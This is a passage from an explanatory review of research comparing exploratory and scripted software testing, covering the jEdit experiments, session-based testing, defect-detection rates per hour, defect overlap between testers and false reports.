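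The checklists record what practitioners include, but the researchers left it to later studies to find out which contents help testers find defects. They chose some of the interviewees for their prominence in discussions of exploratory testing.

### Coverage, reproduction and legal requirements

The focus groups that Ghazi and colleagues held in Sweden give some idea of how far a charter can satisfy a manager. Ten people at Axis and Sony Mobile helped identify factors that matter when choosing among the five levels of exploration. Another ten at Ericsson and Softhouse then discussed how each level affects each factor until they agreed. The table gives four of the resulting ratings.

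| Purpose | Freestyle | High exploration | Medium exploration | Low exploration | Fully scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown defects | Good | Good | Mixed | Neutral | Poor |
| Tracing coverage | Poor | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Reproducing defects | Poor | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Good |
| Checking conformance and legal requirements | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Good |

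According to these ratings, tracing coverage doesn't require a script, because it becomes easy at the medium level, where the charter may name functions or risks but gives no steps. This supports session-based testing, provided that the charters are fairly specific. If a charter has only one broad goal, the manager still has to guess what was covered. One participant said that the sense of coverage was much lower than after ticking off 100 test cases. Ticking off tests can also give false comfort, since the 100 tests may not have been the right ones.

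Reproducing defects is harder, and only full scripts received a good rating for it. Programmers want exact steps so they can see the failure themselves, but a tester who stops to write down every step loses track of the exploration. Software that records the session can help, and Ghazi and colleagues mention research on deriving repeatable steps from such recordings.

Three of the four companies did mostly scripted testing, which may have influenced the ratings. But students who had just tried both approaches described similar problems. In *Are Test Cases Needed?*, Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013) repeated the 2007 experiment with 51 students, who tested jEdit once with test cases and once without. In both experiments, the researchers asked students about each approach's shortcomings. Many said that keeping a log interrupted their exploratory testing and that they didn't know how detailed the log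 should be. Some felt lost because they couldn't decide which area to test next.

The students also rated how well they had covered each group of functions, and gave themselves higher marks when they had used test cases. The difference was small, with an effect size of 0.22, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the largest possible. The ratings measure how thorough the students felt, and in the open answers they complained about poor coverage equally often for both approaches. A charter might have helped those who felt lost, but logging would have been just as much of an interruption, and session-based testing depends on notes.

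Experience in companies has been mixed. In a 2003 report described by Itkonen and Mäntylä, Lyndsay and van Eeden wrote that sessions made the work visible to the test manager, gave testers a sense of how much remained, and increased trust between testers and developers. These are practitioners' impressions of their own method. In a study of exploratory testing at three software companies, Itkonen and a colleague found that managing coverage was the main difficulty, and that defects were hard to reproduce when testers kept poor logs.

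Whether a tester can check legal requirements without a script is a separate question from whether a regulator will accept the results. Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues (2017), in *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing*, report that the seven participants at Ericsson disagreed about the first question. Some requirements concern how long a company stores data or what kind of encryption it uses, and testers differ in how well they know the rules. One participant said that a tester needs a checklist "unless you are a lawyer". The group eventually agreed that only the two most scripted levels were suitable, because testers need clear instructions to make up for their lack of legal knowledge. A charter that listed the rules might provide much of this guidance without prescribing every step.

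At least one regulator accepts unscripted testing for some purposes. In *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes unscripted testing among the ways to gain confidence in software that medical device manufacturers use to produce devices or manage quality. The guidance is not binding and does not cover the software in the devices themselves. According to *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*, a summary of the 2025 version by the law firm Hogan Lovells, manufacturers might consider scripted testing where a failure would carry a high risk and exploratory testing where the risk is lower.

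### The part of the objection that survives

Session-based testing largely answers the complaint that nobody can plan unscripted work. A manager can estimate how many sessions the team has time for, choose their topics, and reorder them when priorities change. The method also makes progress easier to track, but only if charters are specific, notes are honest and debriefings are regular. Jonathan Bach found it especially demanding for the test manager, who had to interpret more figures every day. When a colleague worried that senior testers would resent the paperwork, Bach conceded that good testing does not strictly require so much structure.

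The complaint about repetition is much harder to answer. A manager can issue the same charter again, and Jonathan Bach's team assigned a complete round of regression testing this way. But a second tester, or the same tester a month later, will run different tests. These may reveal new defects, but they make it harder to tell whether a change to the program broke something. Suppose Ana finds after a new release that the editor damages files with very long lines. Unless somebody tried such a file on the old version, she can't tell whether the new release caused the problem. A test case that passed before the change and fails after it gives much clearer evidence.

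Itkonen and Mäntylä acknowledge that test cases may have such advantages, which a comparison of defect counts would not show. Test cases may also help with contracts, certification and dividing work among testers. The researchers expect these benefits to grow with the size of the organisation and the number of times it repeats its regression tests. A team of three testing a prototype may hardly miss these benefits, but a company that must show a customer the result for each of 500 requirements will find session sheets a poor substitute for test cases.

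### Combining the approaches

A team can use exploratory testing to look for new defects and use scripts for the tests it needs to repeat. If Ben finds during a session that replacing text damages a file, he or a colleague can write a regression test with the exact file and steps. The team then has to document only the tests that prove worth repeating.

Shah and colleagues propose a more formal combination. They listed the strengths and weaknesses of each approach, matched the weaknesses of one with the strengths of the other, and designed a process around the result. Testers first explore the program freely to learn about it. They then run test cases that the team derived from the requirements, and finally carry out missions in sessions of 30 to 90 minutes, each followed by a debriefing. The team may reorder or skip steps. The test cases are meant to ensure coverage and satisfy customers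 who want documents, while the sessions leave room for the testers' skill.

The practitioners who reviewed the proposal mostly liked it but had doubts. One feared that debriefings would make managing the team take even longer. The researchers kept the debriefings because another reviewer suggested using them to draft new missions. A third pointed out that each strength might bring its own weaknesses. This is a serious problem for the matching method, because a list can pair "free exploration" with "higher coverage" even though exploring and writing test cases for coverage compete for the same hours.

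Ghazi and colleagues also arrived at a mixture in their calculation with the Ericsson group. The participants divided 100 points among the things they wanted from testing, giving 20 each to verifying requirements, reproducing defects and finding unknown ones, and the other 40 to four further aims. The researchers multiplied these points by each level's rating, from 1 for a negative effect to 3 for a positive one, and divided the testing time in proportion to the totals. Freestyle testing received 16 per cent of the time, high exploration 18, medium 23, low 22 and full scripts 21. The two freest levels would together receive 34 per cent, up from about 20.

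This nearly even split is due in large part to the formula. Even a level with the worst rating for every aim would receive at least a thirteenth of the time, and no level could receive more than three sevenths. The group valued reproducing known defects as highly as finding unknown ones, which supports using both approaches, but the percentages don't show what proportions would be best. The researchers recommend the method mainly as a way to start a discussion.

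Researchers later tried Shah and colleagues' proposed combined process with six testers at a Swedish IT company. It revealed more defects than scripted testing but fewer than exploratory testing. It covered more of the program's functions than exploratory testing did, and about as many as scripted testing. The more experienced testers did best with it. Six people are too few to measure these differences precisely, but the pattern is what one would expect if the time spent on test cases improved coverage and left less time to explore.

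## How many defects each approach finds, and at what cost

Writing test cases takes time but reveals few defects, so a comparison of exploratory and scripted testing should measure both effectiveness (the number of defects found) and efficiency (the number found per hour of effort). Suppose one tester explores a text editor for two hours and finds six defects, while another spends eight hours writing test cases and two hours running them, and finds seven. Scripted testing was slightly more effective, but exploratory testing was more than four times as efficient, at 3 defects per hour compared with 0.7.

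Researchers have not always used "efficiency" and "effectiveness" consistently. Afzal and colleagues define them in this way early in their paper on the text editor jEdit, but in their conclusions they use "efficiency" for the number of defects found in 90 minutes and "effectiveness" for how serious and how well hidden the defects were. The inconsistency matters little in their experiment because both groups worked for the same total time, so the group that found more defects also found more per hour. It matters much more when one group has done hours of work before timing begins.

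### Ninety minutes to run the tests

In 2007 Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius published an experiment with 79 students on a master's course in software testing at the Helsinki University of Technology. About a fifth of the students had worked as testers. Itkonen's doctoral dissertation, *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing* (2011), describes how the experiment worked.

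Each student tested jEdit twice, once with test cases and once without. The researchers chose two sets of functions, A and B, so that nobody would test the same functions twice, and planted 25 defects in set A and 24 in set B. They randomly divided the students into two groups. One group wrote test cases for set A and the other for set B, in their own time and with the ordinary version of the editor, without the planted defects. In the first classroom session everyone tested set A, one group with its test cases and the other by exploring. In the second session everyone tested set B, and the groups swapped approaches. Each session allowed 90 minutes for testing.

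Because every student used both approaches, an unusually good tester raised both averages. One group started with exploratory testing and the other with scripted testing, so practice didn't favor either approach overall.

The students found an average of 7.04 defects when exploring and 6.37 when using test cases. They found more by exploring on both set A (6.28 against 5.36) and set B (7.82 against 7.35). The p-value was 0.088, meaning that if the approaches were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 9% of such experiments. Researchers usually require less than 5% before concluding that a difference is real. The gap was also small compared with the differences between students, at 0.27 standard deviations.

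According to Itkonen, the students found the same number of planted defects with both approaches, and exploratory testing's small lead came from defects that were already in the editor. The choice of planted defects therefore does not explain the lead.

The students spent an average of seven hours writing test cases, but the test cases gave them no visible advantage during the session. Including that time, scripted testing took 8.5 hours and exploratory testing took 1.5.

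### The seven hours on page eight

Bolton considers the treatment of those seven hours by far the most serious problem with the 2007 paper. In DevelopSense's critique, he points out that the paper was meant to compare efficiency but left preparation time out of the comparison, and did not mention the seven hours until the eighth of its ten pages. He also accuses the researchers of confusing efficiency with effectiveness. If two approaches find the same number of defects but one takes more than five times as long, they are equally effective, but the slower one is much less efficient. He asks what else the exploratory testers might have found with seven more hours.

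The correction favours exploratory testing, which Bolton teaches, but he did not claim the experiment as a win for it. He thought comparing two approaches had little value when the people using them were untrained, and he wanted to know which defects each approach had missed. One reader of his critique replied that the paper was the only source he had found of numbers to show managers. Another summarised Bolton's objection by comparing the participants to kittens, which also explore but may reveal little about professional testers.

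Itkonen and Mäntylä later reanalyzed the 2007 data and included the time spent writing test cases. Exploratory testing then found 1.64 more defects per hour than scripted testing, a difference of 1.18 standard deviations, which researchers consider large. Dividing the average number of defects by the average number of hours gives a wider gap, 4.7 defects per hour for exploratory testing and 0.75 for scripted. Including this time resolves the complaint about the missing hours, but the hours are less reliable than the defect counts because the students reported them and nobody watched them work.

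### No time limit

Many students in the 2007 experiment complained that 90 minutes was too short. The time limit may have put scripted testing at a disadvantage, since students who had written many test cases may have run only some of them. Itkonen and Mäntylä therefore removed the limit when they repeated the experiment with 51 students from a later year of the same course.

The students had a few weeks to write test cases and a few more to test, and they recorded their own hours. To keep the work manageable, the researchers used only set B and split it in two. Each student wrote and ran test cases for one half and explored the other half with a charter, which listed the functions, questions to keep in mind and techniques to apply. Set B contained 48 known defects, 24 of which the researchers had planted.

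This time the students found more defects with test cases, an average of 6.06 against 5.47 with exploratory testing. The gap was again 0.27 standard deviations, but in the opposite direction from 2007, and the p-value was almost the same, at 0.093.

Itkonen and Mäntylä conclude that the approaches are equally effective in this setting. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference, but that does not prove equality, and they calculated that the replication had only a 39 per cent chance of detecting such a small effect. Still, there is little sign that either approach has a consistent advantage. Across all 130 students in the two experiments, exploratory testing led by an average of less than a fifth of a defect per student, though this figure is only a rough guide because the tasks differed so much.

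The hours differed far more than the defects:

| Work | Average hours | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 4.58 | 1 | 13 |
| Writing test cases | 14.12 | 5 | 30 |
| Running test cases | 5.35 | 1 | 11 |
| Writing and running together | 19.47 | 7.75 | 38 |

Itkonen and Mäntylä calculated each student's rate of finding defects and averaged the results. Exploratory testing yielded 1.49 defects per hour and scripted testing 0.33. Excluding the time spent writing test cases, scripted testing yielded 1.32, not significantly lower than the exploratory rate. An hour of running test cases therefore yielded about as many defects as an hour of exploring, and nearly all the difference in efficiency came from the time spent writing the test cases.

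The replication also gives a partial and rather discouraging answer to Bolton's question about seven more hours. Students who spent longer running their test cases tended to find more defects, with a correlation of 0.45 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation for exploring was 0.03. Perhaps explorers found most of their defects fairly early. But the students chose their own hours, and some may have kept going because they had found so little, so the correlation can't show whether the same person would find more defects if given more time.

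The saved hours may be more useful if they go to other testers. Itkonen and Mäntylä cite their earlier finding that, for the same total effort, a group of testers under time pressure is more effective than testers without it. They also cite Natalia Juristo and colleagues, who reviewed 25 years of testing experiments and concluded that combining testers reveals more defects than combining techniques.

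### Does scripted testing need more time?

Exploring did slightly better than test cases when time was short and slightly worse when it was not. Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest this may be more than a coincidence, because a tester who has to stop early loses the benefit of the unused test cases. They mention a similar result from an accounting experiment with 179 auditors, in which structured procedures helped less as time pressure increased.

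They also describe a project in which a company had two days to test a web publishing system. The 14 testers were mostly end users with two days of training in exploratory testing. They reported about 150 defects. The company postponed the release and spent three months fixing the worst 65. This shows that exploratory testing can be useful at very short notice, but nobody tested the same system with scripts for comparison.

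The hypothesis is plausible, but the jEdit evidence for it is two small differences that could each be due to chance. The replication also changed more than the time limit, since the students worked outside the classroom, tested fewer functions and chose the order of their tasks.

The students' opinions were a poor guide to which approach found more defects. In 2007 they rated test cases as more useful for finding defects, and in the replication they leaned towards exploring, but both times they had found slightly fewer defects with the approach they favoured. The researchers do not take these conflicting ratings as evidence of a difference. The ratings are also a reason to be cautious about what the focus groups in Sweden expected.

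### Ninety minutes for everything

Afzal and colleagues included preparation time in the session. Their 70 participants had 90 minutes in total, and the scripted testers had to write and run their test cases in that time.

The participants were 46 students and 24 professionals from three companies, two in Europe and one in Asia. The researchers invited only the best 65 per cent of the students on the course, fearing that weaker students would lack the knowledge or motivation to take the task seriously. Half the participants explored and half used test cases, and each person tested only once, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from one approach to the other. Everyone tested set A from the 2007 experiment, with the same planted defects. They received the user's guide and instructions a day earlier but could not open the program until the session began, and they did not know in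 advance which approach they would use.

The exploratory testers found 292 defects, an average of 8.34 each, while the scripted testers found 64, an average of 1.83 each. (The paper's tables add up to 62 for the scripted testers, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.) The difference was more than two standard deviations, and one this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion such experiments. The median for students who used test cases was one defect.

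The amount of writing does not seem to explain this, since the exploratory testers' records averaged about 40 lines of text and screenshots and the scripted testers' averaged 50. But the scripted testers had to work out their tests and expected results before trying them, which left less time to run them. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the exploratory testers may have covered more functions, or that following a detailed plan may have affected how the scripted testers thought, but they did not collect the data to decide between these explanations.

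A comparison with the 2007 experiment suggests that lost preparation time was the main cause. In both experiments, participants tested set A for 90 minutes. Exploratory testers found 6.28 defects in 2007 and 8.34 in the later experiment. Scripted testers found 5.36 in 2007, when they had already spent hours writing test cases, and 1.83 in the later experiment, when they had no separate preparation time. The two experiments had different participants, so the exact proportions mean little, but a difference in talent is unlikely to explain a drop in only one approach.

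In the experiment, scripted testing found only a fifth as many defects as exploration, but the testers had no time to prepare, so the result may not hold for well-prepared scripts.

### One result under three sets of rules

The three experiments mostly agree once all the hours are counted. Without that adjustment, exploratory testing did slightly better than scripted testing in one, slightly worse in another and far better in the third. The rates in this table are average defects divided by average hours, so they differ slightly from the published averages of individual rates.

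| Experiment | Exploring: hours | Exploring: defects | Scripted: hours | Scripted: defects | Defects per hour, exploring | Defects per hour, scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1.5 | 7.04 | 7 writing, 1.5 running | 6.37 | 4.7 | 0.75 |
| Replication | 4.58 | 5.47 | 14.12 writing, 5.35 running | 6.06 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 1.5 | 8.34 | 1.5 for both | 1.83 | 5.6 | 1.2 |

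In each experiment, exploratory testing found roughly four to six times as many defects per hour as scripted testing. The rows are only loosely comparable with one another, because the students in the replication tested fewer functions for longer, which left them fewer defects to find as they went on.

The 2007 experiment and the replication suggest that a team that already has a good set of test cases and an afternoon to spare will find about as many defects by running the test cases as by exploring. If the team has no test cases yet, all three experiments suggest that it will find far more defects by exploring right away than by writing test cases first.

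The exact ratio depends on how thoroughly people write test cases. In the replication, students spent 14 hours writing them for half of set B, whereas students in 2007 spent seven hours on a whole set. The replication's students were graded on the quality of their test cases, which may have encouraged them to write more than a company would want. But even if they had written their test cases in seven hours, scripted testing would have found only about 0.5 defects per hour, less than half the rate for exploratory testing.

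The hours also leave out the time spent writing the exploratory testers' charter and sorting out false reports. In the replication, the scripted testers filed more false reports than the exploratory testers did.

### Can repetition repay the writing?

Teams write a test case once but can run it many times, so it may seem unfair to count all the writing effort against the first run. The replication's figures can be used to calculate how many runs would make up for that effort.

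Let *W* be the hours spent writing test cases, *R* the hours spent running them once, and *E* the hours spent on one round of exploring. After *n* rounds, scripted testing has cost *W* + *nR* hours and exploratory testing *nE*. The two are equal when

*n* = *W* / (*E* − *R*).

In the replication, *W* was 14.12, *R* was 5.35 and *E* was 4.58. Running the test cases took longer than exploring, so the denominator is negative (−0.77) and no number of rounds can make the total times equal. Scripted testing starts about 14 hours behind and falls another 46 minutes behind with every round.

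| Rounds | Scripted testing, hours | Exploratory testing, hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.47 | 4.58 | 14.89 |
| 2 | 24.82 | 9.16 | 15.66 |
| 5 | 40.87 | 22.90 | 17.97 |
| 10 | 67.62 | 45.80 | 21.82 |

Sharing the test cases among several testers would not help either, because even with the 14 hours divided among them, each would still need longer to run the tests than to explore.

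The students found slightly more defects with test cases than by exploring (0.59 more), but they spent 14.89 more hours. If the difference in defects was real, each additional defect took about 25 hours, compared with about 50 minutes for each defect found by exploring.

These figures come from a single run by people new to the program, and a difference of 46 minutes could easily have gone the other way. If running the test cases had taken half an hour less than exploring, the time saved would have made up for the time spent writing them in the 29th round. Testers would probably also get faster with practice. If the first run takes 5.35 hours, every later run takes 2.5, and exploring never gets faster, scripted testing takes less total time, including the writing, from the ninth round on. A team that releases weekly might reach that point in two months if the program changes so little that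 the tests don't need rewriting.

Automation changes the calculation much more, because *R* falls almost to zero. If automating the test cases took no extra time, they would break even in the fourth round. If it took another 14.12 hours, they would break even in the seventh. Maintaining the tests would delay the break-even point further. Itkonen lists the serious practical difficulties of automation as including the cost of automated tests, the work of maintaining them and their limited ability to reveal new defects on later runs.

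The calculation also treats a round of exploring and a round of scripted testing as interchangeable, although repeated test cases serve mainly as regression tests, while a new round of exploring may reveal new defects. A company that must be certain after every release that its program still calculates tax correctly may be willing to spend 14 hours checking this, but it should not expect those hours to reveal a larger number of new defects.

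### The limits of one text editor

All three experiments used version 4.2 of jEdit, a text editor. It has more than 80,000 lines of code and real users, so it is much more realistic than the small exercises in many testing experiments. But text editors are a familiar kind of program, and Itkonen and Mäntylä warn against applying their results to software such as a car's brake controller, which people test through technical interfaces.

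The editor also contained many defects. Students found 19 in the search-and-replace function alone, which had about 3,000 lines of code, or 6.2 defects per thousand lines. That is within the range other researchers have reported for commercial software, so the planted defects did not make the editor unrealistically bad. But the experiments can't show which approach works better when only a few defects remain. Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that a team might explore first to remove most of the defects and then use more rigorous methods to find the rest, but their experiments did not test this.

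Another weakness of the replication is that the researchers let the students choose the order of work, and 48 of the 51 ran their test cases before they explored. That practice on the program may have made their exploring quicker or better, even though they explored a different set of functions. They may also have been tired of the assignment and eager to finish, which would have had the opposite effect.

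The students in both Finnish experiments had also written test cases before they explored. They may have learned how jEdit works while writing them, which would have helped their exploring even though the time was counted as scripted testing. In the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, the exploratory testers had written no test cases and had not seen the version with planted defects before the session, yet they found more defects on set A than the students who had explored it in 2007. Exploring does not seem to depend on having written test cases first, at least for a familiar kind of program.

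Finally, everyone who used test cases had written their own. Testers who get test cases from somebody else may receive much better ones than a student could write, and they spend no time writing them.

### Other programs and other people's scripts

Two comparisons on other kinds of software agree fairly well with the jEdit results. In 2002 Frank Houdek and two colleagues had students look for defects in executable specifications, which describe how a planned system should behave in a form a computer can run. Some students tried things out, while others used systematic testing or inspection. Afzal and colleagues report that trying things out took less effort and that the techniques did not differ in how many defects they revealed. No single technique revealed a majority of the defects, and only 44 per cent of the defects turned up with more than one technique.

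In 2007, do Nascimento and Machado compared exploratory testing of mobile phone functions with model-based testing, in which testers derive their tests from a formal description of what the phone should do. Itkonen and Mäntylä report that exploratory testing was as effective and more efficient. Neither experiment compared exploratory testing with ordinary test cases, so they support the general pattern but don't replicate the jEdit comparison.

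In two companies that used session-based testing, Itkonen recorded averages of 4.8 and 8.7 defects per hour, similar to the rates for exploratory testing in the two 90-minute experiments. He warns that the data have severe limitations, and they include no scripted testing for comparison.

A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. For *Analysis of Exploration Testing Approach and Conclusions from Implementation in Software Development*, Kędziora, Kałwak and colleagues (2020) recruited 30 professional testers from two companies in Wrocław, Poland. Ten testers worked on each of three commercial products: an app for watching sport on smart televisions, a browser engine for televisions, and a program for checking whether smartphones work properly. None of the testers had tested their product before. After a ten-minute introduction, they explored it for 15 minutes with a stated goal, took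 a short break, and then spent 15 minutes running ready-made test cases for the same functions.

| Product | Defects per tester, exploring | Defects per tester, with test cases | Defects from exploring that the test cases could not reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports app | 2.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Television browser | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Phone checker | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

Test cases did better than exploring on all three products, revealing twice as many defects on the sports app. They still did not replace exploring, because they could not reproduce about two-fifths of the defects that testers found by exploring the sports app and the phone checker.

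Kędziora and colleagues think that the short sessions, the unfamiliar products and the testers' inexperience with exploring may have held the exploratory approach back. Fifteen minutes is very little time to learn how a program works and use that knowledge. The order of the sessions is a more serious problem. Everyone explored first, so they had already used the product and knew about some of its defects when they turned to the test cases. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the test cases from the benefit of going second.

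The comparison also leaves out the time spent writing the test cases. On the sports app, testers with test cases found twice as many defects in 15 minutes, so the two approaches would have been equally efficient if writing the test cases had taken another 15 minutes per tester. Ten testers shared one list, so that is two and a half hours of writing in total. The same calculation gives an hour and a half for the phone checker and about 19 minutes for the television browser. If the lists took longer than this to write and nobody used them again, exploring was more efficient even here. If the companies already had the lists for other reasons, running them was a good use of 15 minutes.

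## Which defects are found, and how many reports are false

Two approaches that reveal equally many defects may still be worth using together if each reveals defects the other misses. If both mostly reveal the same ones, a team may as well use the cheaper approach. The three jEdit experiments provide some evidence on this, because the researchers classified each defect by how hard it was to trigger, how badly it would affect a user, and what kind of problem it was. They also counted false reports, which somebody has to read and reject.

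### How hard a defect is to trigger

The researchers rated difficulty by the number of inputs or actions that must combine before the failure appears. A level 0 defect, such as a missing button, is visible at once. A level 1 defect appears after a single action, such as saving a file, which reveals that the editor has kept only part of it. A level 2 defect requires two together, such as setting an option to a particular value and then running a certain command. A level 3 defect requires three or more.

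The scale doesn't measure how likely a tester is to try the actions that trigger a defect. The jEdit crash on a large line number presumably needs only one input but is easy to miss. A level 2 defect may be easy to find if everyone uses the two functions together.

Severity has five grades, from negligible to critical. The defect types describe what a user would notice, not the mistake in the code. For example, it is a performance defect if the editor stops accepting text after someone types a few characters quickly, and a usability defect if the window for opening files always starts in the C: directory.

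### Harder and more serious defects in one experiment of three

In the study by Afzal and colleagues, scripted testers had 90 minutes to write and run their test cases. Defects that needed two or more conditions to trigger them made up 35 per cent of those found by exploring and 21 per cent of those found with test cases. Severe or critical defects made up 45 per cent of those found by exploring and 26 per cent of those found with test cases. These figures count each tester's discoveries separately, so a defect that ten testers found counts ten times.

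The researchers conclude that exploring is better at revealing difficult defects and potentially also critical ones. Their significance tests only weakly support this, because the tests compared the number of discoveries at each level. The exploratory testers made nearly five times as many discoveries overall, so they would be expected to find more defects of almost any kind. The share of each group's discoveries at each level is more informative, but the scripted testers made only 62 discoveries. If 35 per cent of those had needed two or more conditions, the count would have been 22 instead of 13, a difference of only nine among 35 people.

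The paper's figures for the scripted testers are also inconsistent. The total is 64 defects in the text, 62 in the main tables, and 51 when the separate tables for students and professionals are added together. The main tables include two level 3 defects and two critical ones that are missing from the separate tables.

The main pattern holds despite these discrepancies. In the separate tables, 22 per cent of the scripted testers' defects needed two or more conditions and 20 per cent were severe or critical. The discrepancies do undermine one result about defect types. Afzal and colleagues had expected exploratory testing to reveal more of the visible defects in menus, windows and messages, but these made up 13 per cent of the scripted testers' discoveries and only 7 per cent of the exploratory testers'. In the separate tables, only two of the scripted testers' 51 defects, or 4 per cent, were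 of this kind, so the unexpected result may be a counting error.

In the two Finnish experiments, the defects found by exploratory and scripted testing did not differ significantly in difficulty, severity or type. The table gives the shares for all three, calculated from the published counts.

| Experiment | Two or more conditions, exploring | Two or more conditions, scripted | Severe or critical, exploring | Severe or critical, scripted |
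|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, 79 students | 20% | 18% | 37% | 42% |
| Replication, 51 students | 46% | 51% | 40% | 39% |
| Later experiment, 70 students and professionals | 35% | 21% | 45% | 26% |

In 2007 the students made 53 more discoveries by exploring than with test cases, but this entire lead came from defects of normal severity or lower. By Itkonen's figures, they made 212 discoveries of severe and critical defects with test cases and 204 by exploring. The two approaches were even closer in the replication.

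Lack of time probably explains why the later experiment had different results. Afzal and colleagues suggest that their scripted testers were too rushed to concentrate on some of the critical functions. They also think people find it hard to write test cases for anything beyond the simplest combinations. The replication counts against this second idea, because students who had a few weeks to write test cases found a slightly larger share of the difficult defects with them than by exploring. Hurried test cases seem to reveal mostly simple defects, but there is little evidence that test cases in general do.

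Comparisons are safer within a row than between rows. The experiments used the same editor and overlapping sets of functions, yet the share of difficult defects varies from about a fifth to a half. The extra time may account for some of the high figures in the replication, but the exploratory testers in the other two experiments all had 90 minutes. The researchers may also have applied the scale slightly differently each time.

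The types of defect show no consistent pattern either, even for usability problems, which a tester without a script might be expected to notice more often. In 2007, the students found 19 usability problems by exploring and five with test cases. In the replication, they found seven with each method. In the later experiment, usability problems made up 6 per cent of discoveries by exploring and 18 per cent of those with test cases.

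Most failures that professionals find at work are simple. Itkonen applied the same difficulty scale to the failures that eight testers found in 12 exploratory sessions at their own companies. Of these failures, 8 per cent were directly visible, 45 per cent required one condition, and a third required two or three. Itkonen could not determine the difficulty of the rest.

### Thirty-eight defects in common

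In the replication, the students found mostly the same defects with both approaches, not just similar kinds. Itkonen and Mäntylä report that the students found 40 distinct defects by exploring, 44 with test cases and 46 in all. The students must therefore have found 38 defects both ways (40 + 44 − 46), two only by exploring and six only with test cases.

This overlap is large, but it describes what whole groups found. Each student wrote test cases for half the functions, so the 44 defects come from about 25 different sets of test cases for each half. A company's testers usually share one set. In the Polish experiment, ten testers shared one ready-made list, and its test cases could not reproduce many of the defects they had found by exploring. Exploring may therefore add much more to one fixed set of test cases than to 25 different sets combined.

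Juristo and colleagues concluded that combining testers can help more than combining techniques, and an older experiment on small programs illustrates this. Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012) report in *More Testers* that one tester found 56.5 per cent of the defects on average. Two testers using the same technique found 72.1 per cent, and two using different techniques found 74.8 per cent. The second tester added about 16 percentage points, and using a different technique added less than three more.

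### What 25 testers should have found

If every defect in the replication had been equally easy to find, the students would hardly have missed any. The functions contained 48 known defects, or about 24 in each half. A student who explored one half found 5.47 on average, which is about 23 per cent. About 25 students explored each half. If each had a 23 per cent chance of finding a given defect, and they worked independently, the chance that all of them would miss it is

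(1 − 0.23)^25 ≈ 0.0015,

or about one in 700. Across 48 defects, the expected number missed is 0.07. In fact, the explorers missed eight.

Differences in skill between testers can't explain this, because for a given average they make it less likely that everyone misses a defect. Two testers who each have a 23 per cent chance of finding a defect will both miss it 59 per cent of the time (0.77 × 0.77). If one has a 6 per cent chance and the other 40, the average is the same, but both will miss it only 56 per cent of the time (0.94 × 0.60). Some defects must therefore be much harder to find than the average suggests.

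Many combinations of detection rates would fit the result. For example, each tester might have a 2 per cent chance of finding each of 13 hard defects and about a 30 per cent chance of finding each of the other 35. The average would still be 23 per cent, but 25 testers would miss about eight of the hard defects and almost none of the others.

The same example suggests caution about the eight defects that students found with only one approach. If each tester has a 2 per cent chance of finding a hard defect with either approach, a group of 25 explorers and a group of 25 scripted testers each have about a 40 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that exactly one group finds it is about 48 per cent, so luck alone would lead to about six of the 13 hard defects being found with only one approach, which is not much lower than the actual eight. The split of two and six does not mean much either,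 since eight coin tosses give a result at least this uneven about 29 per cent of the time.

Mäntylä and Itkonen measured how much each additional tester contributes. They combined each student's results from both approaches, added the 51 students to a group one at a time, in 10,000 random orders, and counted the distinct defects found after each addition. The last column of the table shows what the results would be if all 48 defects were equally easy to find.

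| Testers | Distinct defects found, on average | Expected if all defects were equally easy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 17.0 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 25.4 | 35.4 |
| 10 | 32.5 | 44.7 |
| 40 | 44.4 | 48.0 |

If all the defects had been equally easy to find, ten testers would have missed about three. They actually missed about 15, and even after 40 testers, one more would still find an average of 0.15 new defects. Mäntylä and Itkonen explain that many of the defects were each found by only one or two people.

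This helps explain why a hurried group can find more defects than one tester does in the same total time. Five students from the 2007 experiment, working two hours each, together found an average of 19.3 distinct defects. A single student from the replication, working nearly ten hours on the same functions, found an average of 11.3. These hours exclude time spent writing test cases. One tester's results are therefore a poor guide to the defects that remain in a program, whichever approach the tester used.

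### How many reports are false

A false report is one that repeats an earlier report, that nobody can understand or that describes no real defect. In all three experiments, people filed fewer false reports on average when exploring. The percentages below are the average number of false reports divided by the average number of all reports.

| Experiment | False reports per person, exploring | False reports per person, scripted | Share of reports, exploring | Share of reports, scripted |
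|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1.03 | 2.08 | 13% | 25% |
| Replication | 1.84 | 2.90 | 25% | 32% |
| Later experiment | 0.77 | 1.26 | 8% | 41% |

The number of false reports differed significantly between the two methods in the 2007 study and in the replication, where the p-value was 0.006. Itkonen and Mäntylä also calculated the percentage of each student's reports that were false. These percentages averaged 22.6 for exploratory testing and 27.7 for testing with test cases, which was also a statistically significant difference.

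Afzal and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of false reports between exploratory testing and testing with test cases (p = 0.522). The median was zero for both students and professionals with either approach, so a minority of participants filed all the false reports, and a few careless people could easily have changed the averages. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It gives totals of 27 false reports for exploring and 44 for test cases, but its separate figures for exploring are 35 for students and nine for professionals, which add up to 44. If the separate figures are right, the two approaches produced the same number of false reports.

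The share of false reports still differs greatly. The exploratory testers reported 292 real defects, so 44 false reports would be 13 per cent of their total. The scripted testers filed 44 false reports and only 64 real ones, so about two in five of their reports were false.

False reports also limit the benefit of adding testers. Each new person files about as many as the last but finds fewer new defects. In the replication, ten students together found about 33 distinct defects and filed about 45 false reports. Mäntylä and Itkonen looked for a reasonable number of testers with a measure called the F-score. If *E* is the share of the known defects that a group finds and *V* is the share of its reports that are valid, counting each defect once, then

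*F* = 2*EV* / (*E* + *V*).

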